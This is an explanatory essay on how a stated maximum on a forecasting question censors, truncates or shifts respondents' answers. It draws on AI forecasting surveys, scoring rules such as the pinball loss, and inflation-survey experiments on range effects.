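# Truncation of expert forecasts at a stated maximum

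## Forecasting questions that state a maximum

A forecasting survey collects people's estimates of something nobody knows yet, such as the price of oil in ten years or the year people will first land on Mars. Many questions have a stated maximum, the largest answer the question allows or shows, such as 100% for a test score, the sum of money at the top of a scale, or the last year on a form. Forecasts often cluster at exactly that maximum, forming a pile-up. The people running the survey combine all the answers into one published figure, which depends partly on how they interpret the answers in the pile-up.

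In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked readers of his website about 30 questions. Half were yes/no questions, which readers answered with a probability. For the other half, readers gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. One question was about the revenue of "AI workers", and Carlini capped the answers at $3 trillion. Less than three months later, in *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) regretted the cap because many respondents had wanted to go higher.

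A respondent who expected revenue between $1 trillion and $8 trillion could enter at most $1 trillion to $3 trillion under the cap. Another respondent who thought anything above $3 trillion close to impossible would enter the same range, so their answers would match even though they disagree by trillions of dollars. The cap also interferes with grading. If revenue turned out to be $5 trillion, the first respondent's recorded range would miss it, even though the range she actually expected included it.

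A stated maximum bears on Carlini's main finding that almost everyone gave ranges that were too narrow. On a question about the share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest, Carlini could already tell that at most half of the respondents would turn out right, whatever happened, though all of them had claimed 90% confidence. He saw the same overconfidence on every question, so the maximum can't be the general explanation. But on the revenue question, a range could be narrow because the respondent was overconfident or because the maximum cut it off, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

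### Quantile forecasts

Carlini's ranges are closely related to quantile forecasts, which are more common. A quantile forecast is a value that the forecaster expects the outcome to fall below with a given probability. Suppose Ana answers the revenue question with a 25% quantile of $0.5 trillion, a 50% quantile of $1.5 trillion and a 75% quantile of $4 trillion. She thinks revenue has a 25% chance of falling below $0.5 trillion, an even chance of falling below $1.5 trillion and a 25% chance of exceeding $4 trillion. Her 50% quantile is also her median forecast. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, typically ask for these three quantiles in their monthly survey of AI specialists. If a forecaster leaves a 5% chance on each side of a 90% range, the ends of the range are her 5% and 95% quantiles.

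Under a cap of $3 trillion, Ana can enter her first two numbers unchanged, including her median of $1.5 trillion, but she has to lower the third from $4 trillion to $3 trillion. Taken literally, her answers now give revenue a 25% chance of exceeding $3 trillion. She actually puts half of her probability above $1.5 trillion and a quarter above $4 trillion, so her chance for revenue above $3 trillion is between 25% and 50%. A maximum affects a person's upper quantiles first, so the median of a forecast can still reflect what the person believes when the upper end is set by the form.

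### How a maximum gets onto the form

The simplest way to enforce a maximum is a number field that rejects larger values. Murphy and colleagues let their panelists type a number or drag a point on a chart, and the form presumably rejected percentages above 100.

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, forecasters answer numerical and date questions by dragging a slider that shapes a bell curve over a given range. The slider ends at the range's maximum, but that end may be open, meaning that the outcome can lie beyond it. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* describes an older version of the tool, in which the site calculated an "out of range" percentage from the part of the curve that ran past the end. Even when the end is open, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site collects only the total probability beyond the bound, not how the forecaster would distribute it there. On a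 revenue question with an open end at $3 trillion, a forecaster thinking of $4 trillion and one thinking of $40 trillion could both put 30% above the range.

Other forms offer a list of intervals. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* is a page from a prediction market, where traders' bets set the probabilities. Its list starts at "<5%" and rises in steps of five percentage points to "45% - 50%", followed only by "Other". In one snapshot, each of the four intervals between 30% and 50% stood at 1.4%, and "Other" stood at 3%. Because "Other" covers every share above 50%, readers can't tell from the 3% whether the traders behind it had 55% or 95% in mind.

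A date range with a last year works much like a number field with a maximum, except that some events may never happen, and no year can represent "never". If a form accepts any year up to 2100 and has no box for "never", then 2100 is the closest available answer for a respondent who expects the event in 2101, one who expects it in 2400 and one who thinks it impossible.

Question writers can allow for the answer "never" by asking first whether an event will happen before the maximum year, and then when it will happen if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It first asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI meant, roughly, a commercial AI system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical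 work without costing more than five times as much. Panelists then gave the year in which they expected this agreement, assuming it comes before 2100. The median expert put the probability of agreement before 2100 at 80%. Under that assumption, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which has a forecast probability of 80%, so it is a mistake to read 2050 as the year by which AGI is as likely as not. A single forecaster with exactly these numbers would give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050 and a 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% chance by 2065, so her even-odds year lies between the two. Because the maximum is part of the condition in this format, every answer to the second question must be earlier than 2100. The remaining 20% from the first question covers 2100 onward and "never".

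### Logical bounds, chosen bounds and measurement limits

How far an answer at the maximum can fall below what the forecaster actually expects depends on why the maximum exists. Some maximums are logical bounds, which the quantity cannot exceed by definition. In Carlini's contest question, for example, an AI system cannot beat more than 100% of the other participants. Nobody had to lower their best guess to fit this maximum, and a respondent who entered a range of 0 to 100 was certain to include the true value. Scores on AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare systems, also stop at 100%, though the useful part of the scale may end sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts the saturation point of one coding benchmark at about 90%.

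Carlini chose the $3 trillion cap, and actual revenue could exceed it, so even the widest available range could miss. Choosing such a cap well is hard. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend open bounds if there is "even a small chance" of a value outside the range, but also warn against excessively wide ranges. To follow that advice, a question writer has to forecast, before anyone has answered, how high the value could go and how high people will think it could go. For a quantity that changes quickly, her guess may be out of date within months.

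A measurement limit is the highest value that a test can measure reliably. Suppose a bathroom scale stops at 150 kg, and somebody has to forecast what it will show when a wrestler steps on it. If she thinks the wrestler weighs 180 kg, 150 is a sensible forecast of the reading, even though it is a bad estimate of the wrestler's weight. A higher limit on the answer form would have helped Carlini's respondents, but it wouldn't help here, because the scale would still stop at 150. The limit cuts off the outcome as well as the forecast, so nobody can learn from the scale afterwards whether 180 was a good guess.

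The same question can involve more than one of these. In the prediction market on work hours, the named intervals end at a chosen bound of 50%, below the logical bound of 100%. It helps to consider how answers would change if the maximum were removed. Removing the 100% from the contest question would not change any sensible answer, but according to Carlini, removing the $3 trillion would change many.

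### Censoring and truncation

The effect of a stated maximum on forecasts is usually called censoring in statistics. An answer above the maximum is recorded as the maximum, so a reader knows only that the answer was at least that large. People often call this truncation, using the word loosely for any cutting off at a bound. In statistics, truncation means that cases above the maximum are missing from the data altogether, and the data don't show how many there were.

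In this invented example, ten people each have a single best guess for the revenue of AI workers, and the question states a maximum of $3 trillion.

| | Answers (trillions of dollars) | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the ten believe | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.4, 2, 4, 5, 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 2.72 |
| After censoring at 3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.4, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.52 |
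| After truncation at 3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.4, 2 | 7 | 0.8 | 0.89 |

Censoring hides how far above $3 trillion the last three people's forecasts would have been, and it lowers the mean. It doesn't change the median, because fewer than half of the answers are at the maximum. Readers can still see that three people in ten answered at the maximum. Truncation removes those three answers, which lowers the median by a third, and nothing in the remaining seven shows that any are missing.

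Censored and truncated answers need different corrections. Censored answers can be summarized accurately by reporting that three in ten said $3 trillion or more. An analyst can also fit a curve that treats each 3 as "3 or higher". An analyst who believes the data are truncated tries to infer from the distribution of the visible answers how many others are missing. If she does this to the censored row, she mistakes the three 3s for forecasts of exactly $3 trillion and adds optimistic forecasts to replace answers that were never lost. The opposite error is to treat the seven answers in the bottom row as the whole group, which makes the group seem to contain no optimists.

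Most caps on forecasts produce censoring, because a person who would like to enter 12 can enter the maximum of 3 instead. But not everyone will do this. Carlini told his readers to answer as many or as few questions as they liked, so a reader annoyed by the cap could skip the revenue question, and her forecast would be missing from the data, as in truncation. Another reader might enter 2 because the maximum looks extreme.

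### What an answer at the maximum can mean

In the invented example, the top row of the table shows the beliefs behind the three 3s. A real survey has no such row, so readers who see answers pile up at the maximum have to infer whether an expert who gave that answer believed it, believed a larger number, or was influenced by seeing the maximum.

Respondents can give the maximum of $3 trillion for different reasons. One may have independently estimated revenue at about $3 trillion. Another may believe it will be $12 trillion. A third may have no firm view and would have written $1 trillion in an empty box, but chose $3 trillion because a form that runs into the trillions made such a figure look normal. If Carlini removed the cap and every trace of it from the question, the first respondent's answer would stay the same, the second's would rise and the third's would fall. So without knowing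 how many respondents of each kind there are, we can't tell whether the cap makes the forecasts too low or too high overall. Many respondents to Carlini's question wanted to go higher, which suggests that at least some of the answers at the maximum came from people who believed in a larger figure. But the answers alone don't show how much higher those respondents would have gone, or how many others took their number from the form.

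## How a truthful forecast can land exactly on the maximum

If the respondent who expected $12 trillion wanted only to be as accurate as the form allowed, $3 trillion was the right number to enter, because of how forecasting surveys measure accuracy. Her answer needn't have been careless or strategic.

### The best answer under a cap

The distance between forecast and outcome is a poor measure of a quantile forecast, since Ana expects the revenue of AI workers to fall below her 75% quantile of $4 trillion most of the time. Murphy and colleagues therefore score their panel's quantiles with a penalty known as the pinball loss. For a quantile at level α (0.75 for Ana's upper number), a forecast q and an outcome x, the penalty is:

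- α(x − q) if the outcome is at or above the forecast
- (1 − α)(q − x) if the outcome is below the forecast

At α = 0.75, the loss is 0.75 for each trillion by which revenue exceeds the forecast and 0.25 for each trillion by which it falls short. The penalty for guessing too low is three times the penalty for guessing too high by the same amount, so the forecaster has a reason to guess high.

How high depends on F(q), the probability that the forecaster gives to outcomes below q. Suppose she raises q slightly. If the outcome turns out to be below q, her penalty grows by 1 − α per unit of the increase. If it turns out to be above q, her penalty shrinks by α per unit. Her expected penalty therefore changes at the rate

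(1 − α)F(q) − α(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − α.

Increasing the answer q lowers the expected penalty while F(q) is below α and raises it once F(q) is above α. The expected penalty is therefore lowest where F(q) equals α, which is the true quantile. Because F(q) never falls as q rises, the slope of the expected penalty never falls either, so the expected penalty is convex in q and has no second dip.

When forecasts cannot exceed a maximum U, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by entering the smaller of her true quantile and U. If her true quantile is at or below U, she can enter it, and the expected penalty is lowest there. If it is above U, the expected penalty keeps falling as her answer rises to U, so U is her best permitted answer.

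Suppose Ana gives a 65% probability to revenue below $3 trillion. At that maximum, her expected penalty changes at a rate of 0.65 − 0.75 = −0.10, so a higher forecast would reduce it if the form allowed one. Lowering her forecast to $2 trillion because the maximum looks extreme would raise her expected penalty by between 0.10 and 0.25.

Replacing the pinball loss with another consistent scoring formula wouldn't give Ana a reason to move away from the cap. A formula is consistent for a quantile if reporting the true quantile gives the best expected score, and there are many such formulas. But as Fissler and Ziegel (2017) point out in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, consistency alone doesn't tell us which of two wrong answers is better, and every permitted answer is wrong when the cap is below the true quantile. The cap is then the nearest permitted answer, so no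 other scores better if the formula is also order sensitive, meaning that when two answers lie on the same side of the true quantile, the nearer one never has the worse expected score. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) show in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that, under mild technical conditions, every consistent formula for a quantile has this property.

### Point estimates

Forecasters answer some questions with a single number, which Murphy and colleagues score by squared error, (x − q)², where x is the outcome and q is the answer. If a forecaster's mean for the outcome is m, her expected squared error is the variance of her belief plus (m − q)². Her answer doesn't affect the variance. The second term is smallest at q = m and grows as q moves away from m in either direction, so her best permitted answer is the smaller of m and the stated maximum, U.

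A forecaster's mean can exceed the maximum even when her median is well below it. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to revenue of $1 trillion and a 10% chance to revenue of $30 trillion has a median of $1 trillion but a mean of $3.9 trillion. If the maximum is $3 trillion and forecasts are scored by squared error, she should enter the maximum.

Many forms ask only for a "best guess" and never mention the mean or the median. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that such forecasts can't be evaluated meaningfully, because different people will report different features of their beliefs. In his simulation of a volatile asset price, a statistician who knows the process behind the price always forecasts its true mean, while a pessimist forecasts 0.05 every day. The statistician has a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly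 lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and in this example the median is less than half the mean. So when a capped question doesn't specify which to report, two people with identical beliefs may give different answers, one at the maximum and the other well below it.

At a chosen bound, then, even a perfectly accurate forecaster's answer of U says only that her quantile or mean is at least U.

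### What a quantile of 100% commits a forecaster to

Gneiting's theory assumes that the permitted answers and the possible outcomes are the same set of numbers. Carlini's cap violates this assumption, but a logical bound such as the 100% maximum on a test score does not, so a forecast of 100% has a definite meaning there.

By definition, the probability of an outcome below an α-quantile is at most α. A forecaster whose α-quantile is 100% therefore gives a perfect score a probability of at least 1 − α. That probability is at least 75% if the 25% quantile is 100%, at least 50% if the median is 100%, and at least 25% if the 75% quantile is 100%.

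| Forecaster's probability of a perfect score | 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 100 | below 100 | below 100 |
| 40% | below 100 | below 100 | 100 |
| 60% | below 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Putting a quantile at 100% is a strong commitment, because a perfect score requires the system to be marked correct on every problem, including any with a wrong answer key. Someone who is sure the score will be between 97% and 99.9% should not put any quantile at 100%.

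Here too, forecasters who disagree can both enter the maximum. One who gives a perfect score a 55% chance and one who gives it a 99% chance both have a median of 100%. Asking for several quantiles narrows down the probability that each gives to a perfect score. If a forecaster enters 96% as her median and 100% as her 75% quantile, her probability of a perfect score must be between 25% and 50%.

A forecaster whose point estimate is scored by squared error should report her mean. That mean is 100% only if she is certain of a perfect score, because any chance of a lower score reduces it and scores above 100% are impossible. Someone who gives a 60% chance to a score of 100% and a 40% chance to a score of 90% has a median of 100% but a mean of 96%.

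The rule for quantiles also applies to a reading that stops at a measurement limit. A forecaster who gives a median of 150 kg for the bathroom scale is saying there is at least a 50% chance that the scale will show its maximum.

### Rounding

Some people who answer 100% may have rounded up, so the answer doesn't always reflect a strong belief in a perfect score. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, a large US survey that asks older people for the percent chance of various future events.

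In the middle of a scale, rounding errors roughly cancel. If people round to the nearest 5, an answer of 90 stands for anything between 87.5 and 92.5. But an answer of 100 stands for values between 97.5 and 100, so rounding to the maximum can only raise a forecast. The scoring penalty for this rounding is small. For a forecaster whose true median is 98, entering 100 adds at most 1 point to the expected pinball loss, while missing the outcome by 20 points gives a loss of 10.

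However, some evidence suggests that people round less near the ends of a scale. *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations in the health and retirement study* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022) examines the survey's answers from 2002 to 2014 and finds that about half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while only about 5% did the opposite. A person who answers 40 and 60 mid-scale may therefore still distinguish 97 from 100, so her round numbers elsewhere don't prove that her 100 is rounded. Both studies are about the chances of events, and people may treat test scores differently.

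Respondents' rounding habits were quite stable from one round of the survey to the next, so they help in interpreting an answer. Giustinelli and colleagues infer how coarsely each person rounds in each part of the scale, then replace each answer with the interval of beliefs it could represent. The interval for an answer of 100 would be narrow if the forecaster has also given answers of 93 and 98, but would reach down to about 95 if she uses only multiples of 10.

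### Random error that the bound cuts on one side

Forecasts also contain random error. A forecaster may extend a trend line carelessly or overshoot when she drags a point on a chart, and she might have entered a different number on another day. Far from the maximum, such errors go both ways and average out, but near it the form cuts off the upward ones.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is 97%, but the answer she gives is 5 points too high or 5 points too low, equally often. Half the time she enters 92. The other half she would enter 102, but the form's maximum is 100, so she enters 100. Half her answers are therefore exactly 100%, although she never believed the event was certain, and her answers average 96%, which is lower than her belief. If she believed 94%, the same error would give answers of 89 and 99, which average 94, so the maximum would cause no distortion.

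This example is a small version of a puzzle in psychology. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, started from two bodies of research that seemed to contradict each other. Studies that started from the objective probability and looked at people's answers found the answers too cautious, while studies that started from the answers and looked at how often they came true found overconfidence. Erev and his colleagues showed that random error can produce both patterns, even if the underlying judgments are perfectly calibrated. Our forecaster shows both patterns too. When she believes 97, her average answer is 96, which is slightly too cautious. When she answers 100, her belief is 3 points lower, so the answer is too extreme.

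Harvey (1997) objects that those who explain overconfidence by random error seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what psychologists originally set out to explain. The objection matters for whether people are really overconfident, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic at the maximum, which holds for any error large enough to push a forecast past it.

If random errors are symmetric, for every forecaster whom error moves from 97% up to the maximum, there should be about one whom it moves down to the low 90s. Random error would therefore not easily explain many answers at 100% with hardly any just below it. Rounding to multiples of 5 or 10 would also tend to produce smaller clusters at 90% or 95%.

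### Prizes for the top rank

So far the forecaster has wanted the best expected score. A prize for the highest-ranked forecaster gives her a different goal.

A forecaster believes an event is 80% likely, and her rivals' answers range from 40% to 95%. Each answer is graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. If she answers truthfully, her expected score is 0.16, but she can't come first, because the rival at 95% beats her if the event happens and the rival at 40% beats her if it doesn't. If she answers 100%, her expected score worsens to 0.20, but she has an 80% chance of winning. An answer of 96% would give her the same chance of winning, but she would need to know her rivals' answers to choose it, whereas nobody can beat an answer of 100% if the event happens.

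Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They find that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate toward zero or one. They note that this can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident to anyone who takes their reports at face value.

Murphy and colleagues cite this result as a caution about their own scoring, since large prizes for top performers could encourage more extreme forecasts. Their experts earn $2,000 for a full year of participation, whatever they forecast, and can also win accuracy prizes. They leave the full method for calculating the prizes to a later update, so it's hard to say how strongly the prizes encourage extreme forecasts.

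For benchmark scores, a forecaster who wants to beat her rivals may also exaggerate without going all the way to the maximum. If the highest rival forecast is 90% and she enters 91%, she will be closer than that rival whenever the score is above 90.5%. If she enters 100%, she will be closer only when the score is above 95%. A forecaster who can guess her rivals' forecasts therefore has a reason to go slightly above them. She would enter 100% only if she expected others to be nearly there already or thought a perfect score fairly likely.

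## Whether the stated maximum changes the answer

If forecasters make up their minds before they open the form, the maximum only censors the answers above it, and this censoring explains the whole pile-up. Somebody who expects the revenue of AI workers to be $1 trillion enters $1 trillion whether the range ends at $3 trillion or $30 trillion.

A rival explanation is that people partly infer their answers from the form. This range effect can also change answers well below the maximum. A respondent with no firm view might choose $1 trillion as a moderate-looking answer when the range ends at $3 trillion, but $8 trillion when it ends at $30 trillion.

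Censoring usually doesn't change the group's median, but a range effect makes the median depend partly on the maximum that the question writer picked. Handling the top answers correctly doesn't remove this effect from the other answers.

A range effect can arise because respondents take the range as information, assuming that the question's writers know something about the subject and chose a range that covers the plausible values. Or the range may act as an anchor, a number that people start from and adjust too little. A respondent who has learned from the range should also answer later questions on the subject differently, whereas an anchored respondent may return to her usual answer once the range is gone.

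### What people read into a scale

Some of the early evidence comes from two experiments in *Response Scales* (Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues, 1985), one with 132 adults and one with 79 employees. People reported how much television they watched each day by choosing from one of two lists. One list rose in half-hour steps from "up to half an hour" to "more than 2½ hours", and the other started at "up to 2½ hours" and went up from there. Both lists had a truthful option for everyone, so the share of people reporting more than 2½ hours should have been the same, but the reports shifted with the list. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023) note in *Measuring Inflation Expectations* that other researchers have replicated this several times.

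Schwarz and colleagues (1991), in *Response Scales as Frames of Reference*, attribute the effect to respondents' assumption that the lowest and highest options on the list match the extremes of the population. Ticking a box then amounts to saying where they stand among other people. Someone who can't remember her viewing hours but thinks of herself as average can choose a box near the middle.

Similarly, an AI researcher who thinks she is slightly more optimistic than her colleagues might forecast a year slightly before the middle of the range. But reporting a habit is different from forecasting, and the television lists changed both the lowest and highest options, so these experiments show only that a range can influence answers.

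### Moving the range of an inflation question

In December 2021, Becker and colleagues asked 1,301 people in the United States to forecast inflation over the next 12 months by dividing 100% probability among a list of intervals. They randomly gave each person one of 13 versions of the list, with about 100 people per version. The standard version, from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, has eight intervals between −12% and 12%, plus an open interval at each end for anything beyond.

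Four other versions moved the whole list up or down. The last column of this table gives the average probability respondents assigned to deflation (falling prices).

| Closed intervals | Top interval | Probability of deflation |
|---|---|---|
| −24% to 0% | above 0% | 35.7% |
| −16% to 8% | above 8% | 18.4% |
| −12% to 12% (standard) | above 12% | 9.3% |
| −8% to 16% | above 16% | 5.9% |
| 0% to 24% | above 24% | 3.0% |

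The top row works much like a question with a stated maximum of 0%, because a single interval covers every positive inflation rate. Respondents who saw the standard list gave deflation a probability of 9.3%. Under pure censoring, those who saw the lowest list would also have given it 9.3% and put the other 90.7% in the top interval. Instead they gave deflation 35.7% and put 64.3% in the top interval. They placed about 26 percentage points more probability below the maximum than they would have under pure censoring.

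These people probably didn't think deflation was so likely. Prices had risen by 7.2% over the previous year. When the next question asked only whether there would be inflation or deflation, 95 of the 99 respondents who had seen the lowest list said inflation. Everyone then typed a single number for the inflation rate, and none of the four groups whose list had been moved gave answers significantly different from the standard group's. The range had changed people's answers to the question that displayed it, but there was no clear sign that it had changed their beliefs.

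Becker and colleagues see this as evidence that people are biased in how they fill in the list, and against the idea that they learned from it. But they find some support for learning in another result. Moving the list down by 12 points lowered the average forecast by 5.9 points, while moving it up by 12 points raised the average by only 2.6. If people were simply drawn toward the middle of the list, both moves should have changed the average by the same amount.

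However, part of that 5.9-point drop comes from how the researchers calculated averages. To turn an open interval into a number, they assumed it was twice as wide as its neighbor. On the lowest list, the top interval therefore ran from 0% to 8%. In one of their two methods, which places the probability at the middle of each interval, a respondent who was certain of 7% inflation would count as expecting 4%. The probabilities in the table don't depend on this assumption, so they are better evidence than the averages.

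Nine of the ten intervals on the lowest list described deflation, and respondents who didn't know the word "deflation" could have mistaken it for inflation. The researchers also moved the middle and bottom of the list along with the top, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a maximum.

The result also seems to hold in Germany, where the central bank included two of the altered lists in its household survey in June 2022. Moving the list up by four points lowered the probability households gave to deflation from 7.1% to 3.7%, with more than 1,350 households in each group. The same change also lowered this probability in the smaller US groups, but the effect was not clearly significant. Becker and colleagues found little evidence that education, financial literacy or knowing the central bank's inflation target protected people from the effect.

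### Changing the intervals without changing the maximum

A list of options can influence answers even if its endpoints don't change. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean toward an equal share for each option they are shown. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know.

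Suppose a question about the arrival year of some AI system offers three intervals: before 2035, 2035 to 2050, and after 2050. Equal shares would give 33% to "after 2050". The question writer then replaces the last interval with three: 2051 to 2075, 2076 to 2100, and after 2100. Three of the five intervals now fall after 2050, so equal shares would give those years 60%. A forecaster who believes the probability for those years is 20%, but adjusts only halfway from equal shares toward that figure, would report about 27% on the first list and 40% on the second.

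Becker and colleagues found this pattern in their inflation data. One of their lists kept the range of −12% to 12% but had four extra intervals near the middle. The extra intervals raised the average probability of inflation between −2% and 2% from 13.0% to 20.5%, and in Germany from 5.7% to 8.8%.

They also widened or narrowed every interval in the list, keeping it centered on zero. Somebody who expects inflation between 0% and 8% needs three intervals of the standard list to express that, but only one if every interval is four times as wide. Yet respondents used about six intervals on average, whatever the width. When the researchers doubled the width of every interval, the average reported uncertainty roughly doubled, from a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points to 6.1.

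If a question writer extends a list from 2050 to 2100 by adding intervals, experts may assign some probability after 2050 only because the new intervals are there, rather than because the shorter list had left no room for it. In the journal version of their paper, Becker and colleagues (2026) warn that such questions may lead to severe misestimates of people's true expectations and spurious changes in reported uncertainty.

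### Fixed intervals and free answers

*On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations* (Boctor, Coibion and colleagues, 2024) compared a question that listed fixed intervals with one that had no list. In November 2020, about 7,000 US households gave their inflation expectations in three ways. Each household assigned probabilities to the New York Fed's ten intervals. It also chose its own low, medium and high inflation rates and assigned a probability to each. Finally, it typed a single number.

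The single numbers are a rough benchmark. A household whose single number was 10 points higher than another's had an average about 6.1 points higher from the free rates, but only about 1.1 points higher from the fixed intervals. The averages from the fixed intervals leveled off among households with high single numbers.

Boctor and colleagues point out that both accounts can explain this. A household that expects 25% inflation can't choose anything higher than "12% or more", which is censoring. It may also conclude from the list of intervals that 25% is far too high and move some of its probability to lower intervals, which is a range effect.

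The bottom of the list is more informative, because a limit at the top can't create a belief in deflation. Even after the researchers dropped households whose single-number answer was below −1%, the remaining households gave deflation a probability of up to 33.5% on the fixed list but only 1.3% when they chose their own rates. About 29% of households gave some probability to every interval, including a fall in prices of more than 12%, as happened in the recession of 1921. Some may have felt they had to put something in every box. Others may have confused inflation with deflation, which Boctor and colleagues suspect happened in parts of their data.

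For unemployment, the list went up to "more than 20%", which left more room above what most households expected, and the answers from the list agreed better with the single numbers. This fits the view that a generous maximum distorts answers less, although people may also understand unemployment better than inflation. Because each household answered every question in a different format, it's impossible to tell from this study how much of the disagreement came from the range itself.

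### Uncertain respondents

A range probably influences people more when they doubt their own answers. Enke and Graeber (2019), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, found that the less sure people are that they have the right answer to a problem, the more their answers shrink toward a default. Unsure people therefore tend to overestimate the chances of unlikely events and underestimate the chances of likely ones.

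Enke and Graeber found this in choices between gambles, in how people update their beliefs on new evidence, and in surveys about the economy. They also varied how uncertain people were and where the default lay, so they have evidence about causes as well as a correlation. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and two colleagues, 2025) reports 30 later experiments on a wide range of economic decisions. In 93% of them, the more uncertain people were, the less they responded to the facts of the problem.

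On a form with a stated range, the default could be the middle of the range. Suppose a respondent expects an AI milestone in 2040, and her answer is a weighted average of that year (80%) and the middle of the range (20%). If the form runs from 2026 to 2100, the middle is 2063 and she answers about 2045. If it runs from 2026 to 2050, the middle is 2038 and she answers about 2040. Her answer is about five years later on the form with the higher maximum, even though the year she expects is well below both maximums.

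The same pull can make a pile-up at the maximum smaller. On the form ending in 2050, a respondent who expects the milestone in 2052 would answer 2049, whereas under pure censoring she would have entered 2050. So a small pile-up doesn't prove that the maximum had little influence.

Becker and colleagues point out that repeating a survey with the same range doesn't solve the problem, because how far answers are pulled toward the middle of the range depends on what people believe at the time. On the form ending in 2100, a respondent who believes 2063 answers 2063, since that is the middle of the range. If she later comes to believe 2043, she answers 2047. Her belief has moved by 20 years but her answer by only 16, so the published trend would understate how much she changed her mind.

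It is unclear how much of this applies to experts. An AI researcher knows far more about AI than a typical household knows about inflation, but may be just as unsure about a milestone decades away.

### Professional surveys that ran out of range

The inflation experiments tested members of the public. Becker and colleagues think professional forecasters may be less prone to these biases, and call for more research. They cite one related result about professionals, from *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys* by Glas and Hartmann (2022). When a survey's intervals became half as wide, professional forecasters used only slightly more of them, rather than twice as many, and their reported uncertainty dropped noticeably.

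In autumn 2008, the European Central Bank sent a questionnaire to the participants in its Survey of Professional Forecasters. Many participants used statistical models, but judgment also played a key role, particularly in the probabilities they assigned to intervals (Meyler and Rubene, 2009). A list of intervals could influence that judgment.

The financial crisis soon pushed the survey's forecasts far below their usual level. In February 2009, participants expected the euro area's economy to shrink by 1.7% that year, two percentage points lower than in the previous survey and by far the largest revision since the survey began in 1999 (RTÉ, 2009, *Euro forecasters see lower growth in 2009*). By May, RTÉ reported, the forecast had fallen to −3.4%.

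The ECB's data (2019) on growth forecasts for 2009 include an interval of "less than −1.0". A stated minimum like this causes the same problem as a stated maximum. A forecaster expecting −1.7% and one expecting −5% could both have put nearly all their probability in that interval. The data for the same year also include an interval from −4.0% to −3.6%. A single form couldn't sensibly contain both intervals, so the bank must have extended the range while people were still forecasting 2009.

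The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs a similar survey in the United States. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, its forecasters raised their median forecast for average unemployment in 2020 from 3.6% to 10.8% within three months. The bank's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) used new intervals for both unemployment and economic growth. It had the same number of intervals as the previous survey, 10 for unemployment and 11 for growth, so the bank had redrawn them and not just added some at the ends.

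Neither episode shows whether the old range had influenced answers within it. The range changed during an economic collapse, when any attentive forecaster would have changed her probabilities anyway.

The Philadelphia survey offers a small clue, because it used the new unemployment intervals for all four years that participants forecast. Participants gave unemployment of 10% or more a 65% chance in 2020, but only a 2% chance in 2023, when they expected the crisis to be over. Spreading their probability equally over the ten intervals would have put at least 10% on unemployment that high. So they did not fill in the intervals mechanically, as some households seem to have done. A weaker range effect is still possible, and nobody knows how the same people would have answered with the old intervals.

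Keeping the range fixed has drawbacks too. The New York Fed didn't change the list of intervals in its household survey when inflation rose, and by March 2022 respondents were putting more than 20% of their probability in the top interval, compared with less than 7% in 2017 to 2019. Becker and colleagues suggest that a survey that needs a new range should give the old list to some participants and the new list to the rest for a while.

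### Assigning different maximums at random

The best test of whether a stated maximum changes answers is to randomly assign respondents to a form with either a lower or a higher maximum and keep everything else the same. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should hold similar beliefs.

If the maximum only hides answers, then:

- the answers below the lower maximum are distributed in the same way on both forms, apart from chance differences
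- the share of answers exactly at the lower maximum on the shorter form equals the share at or above that value on the longer form

In this invented example, 100 people get a form with a stated maximum of 2100, and another 100 get a form with a maximum of 2050. On the 2100 form, 20% give a year after 2050 and, for simplicity, nobody answers exactly 2050. The other columns show three possible results on the 2050 form.

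| Answer | Form ending 2100 | Form ending 2050: answers hidden | Form ending 2050: answers changed | Form ending 2050: 13 people skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | 20% | 20% | 30% | 23% |
| 2031–2040 | 35% | 35% | 38% | 40% |
| 2041–2049 | 25% | 25% | 24% | 29% |
| 2050 | 0% | 20% | 8% | 8% |
| After 2050 | 20% | – | – | – |

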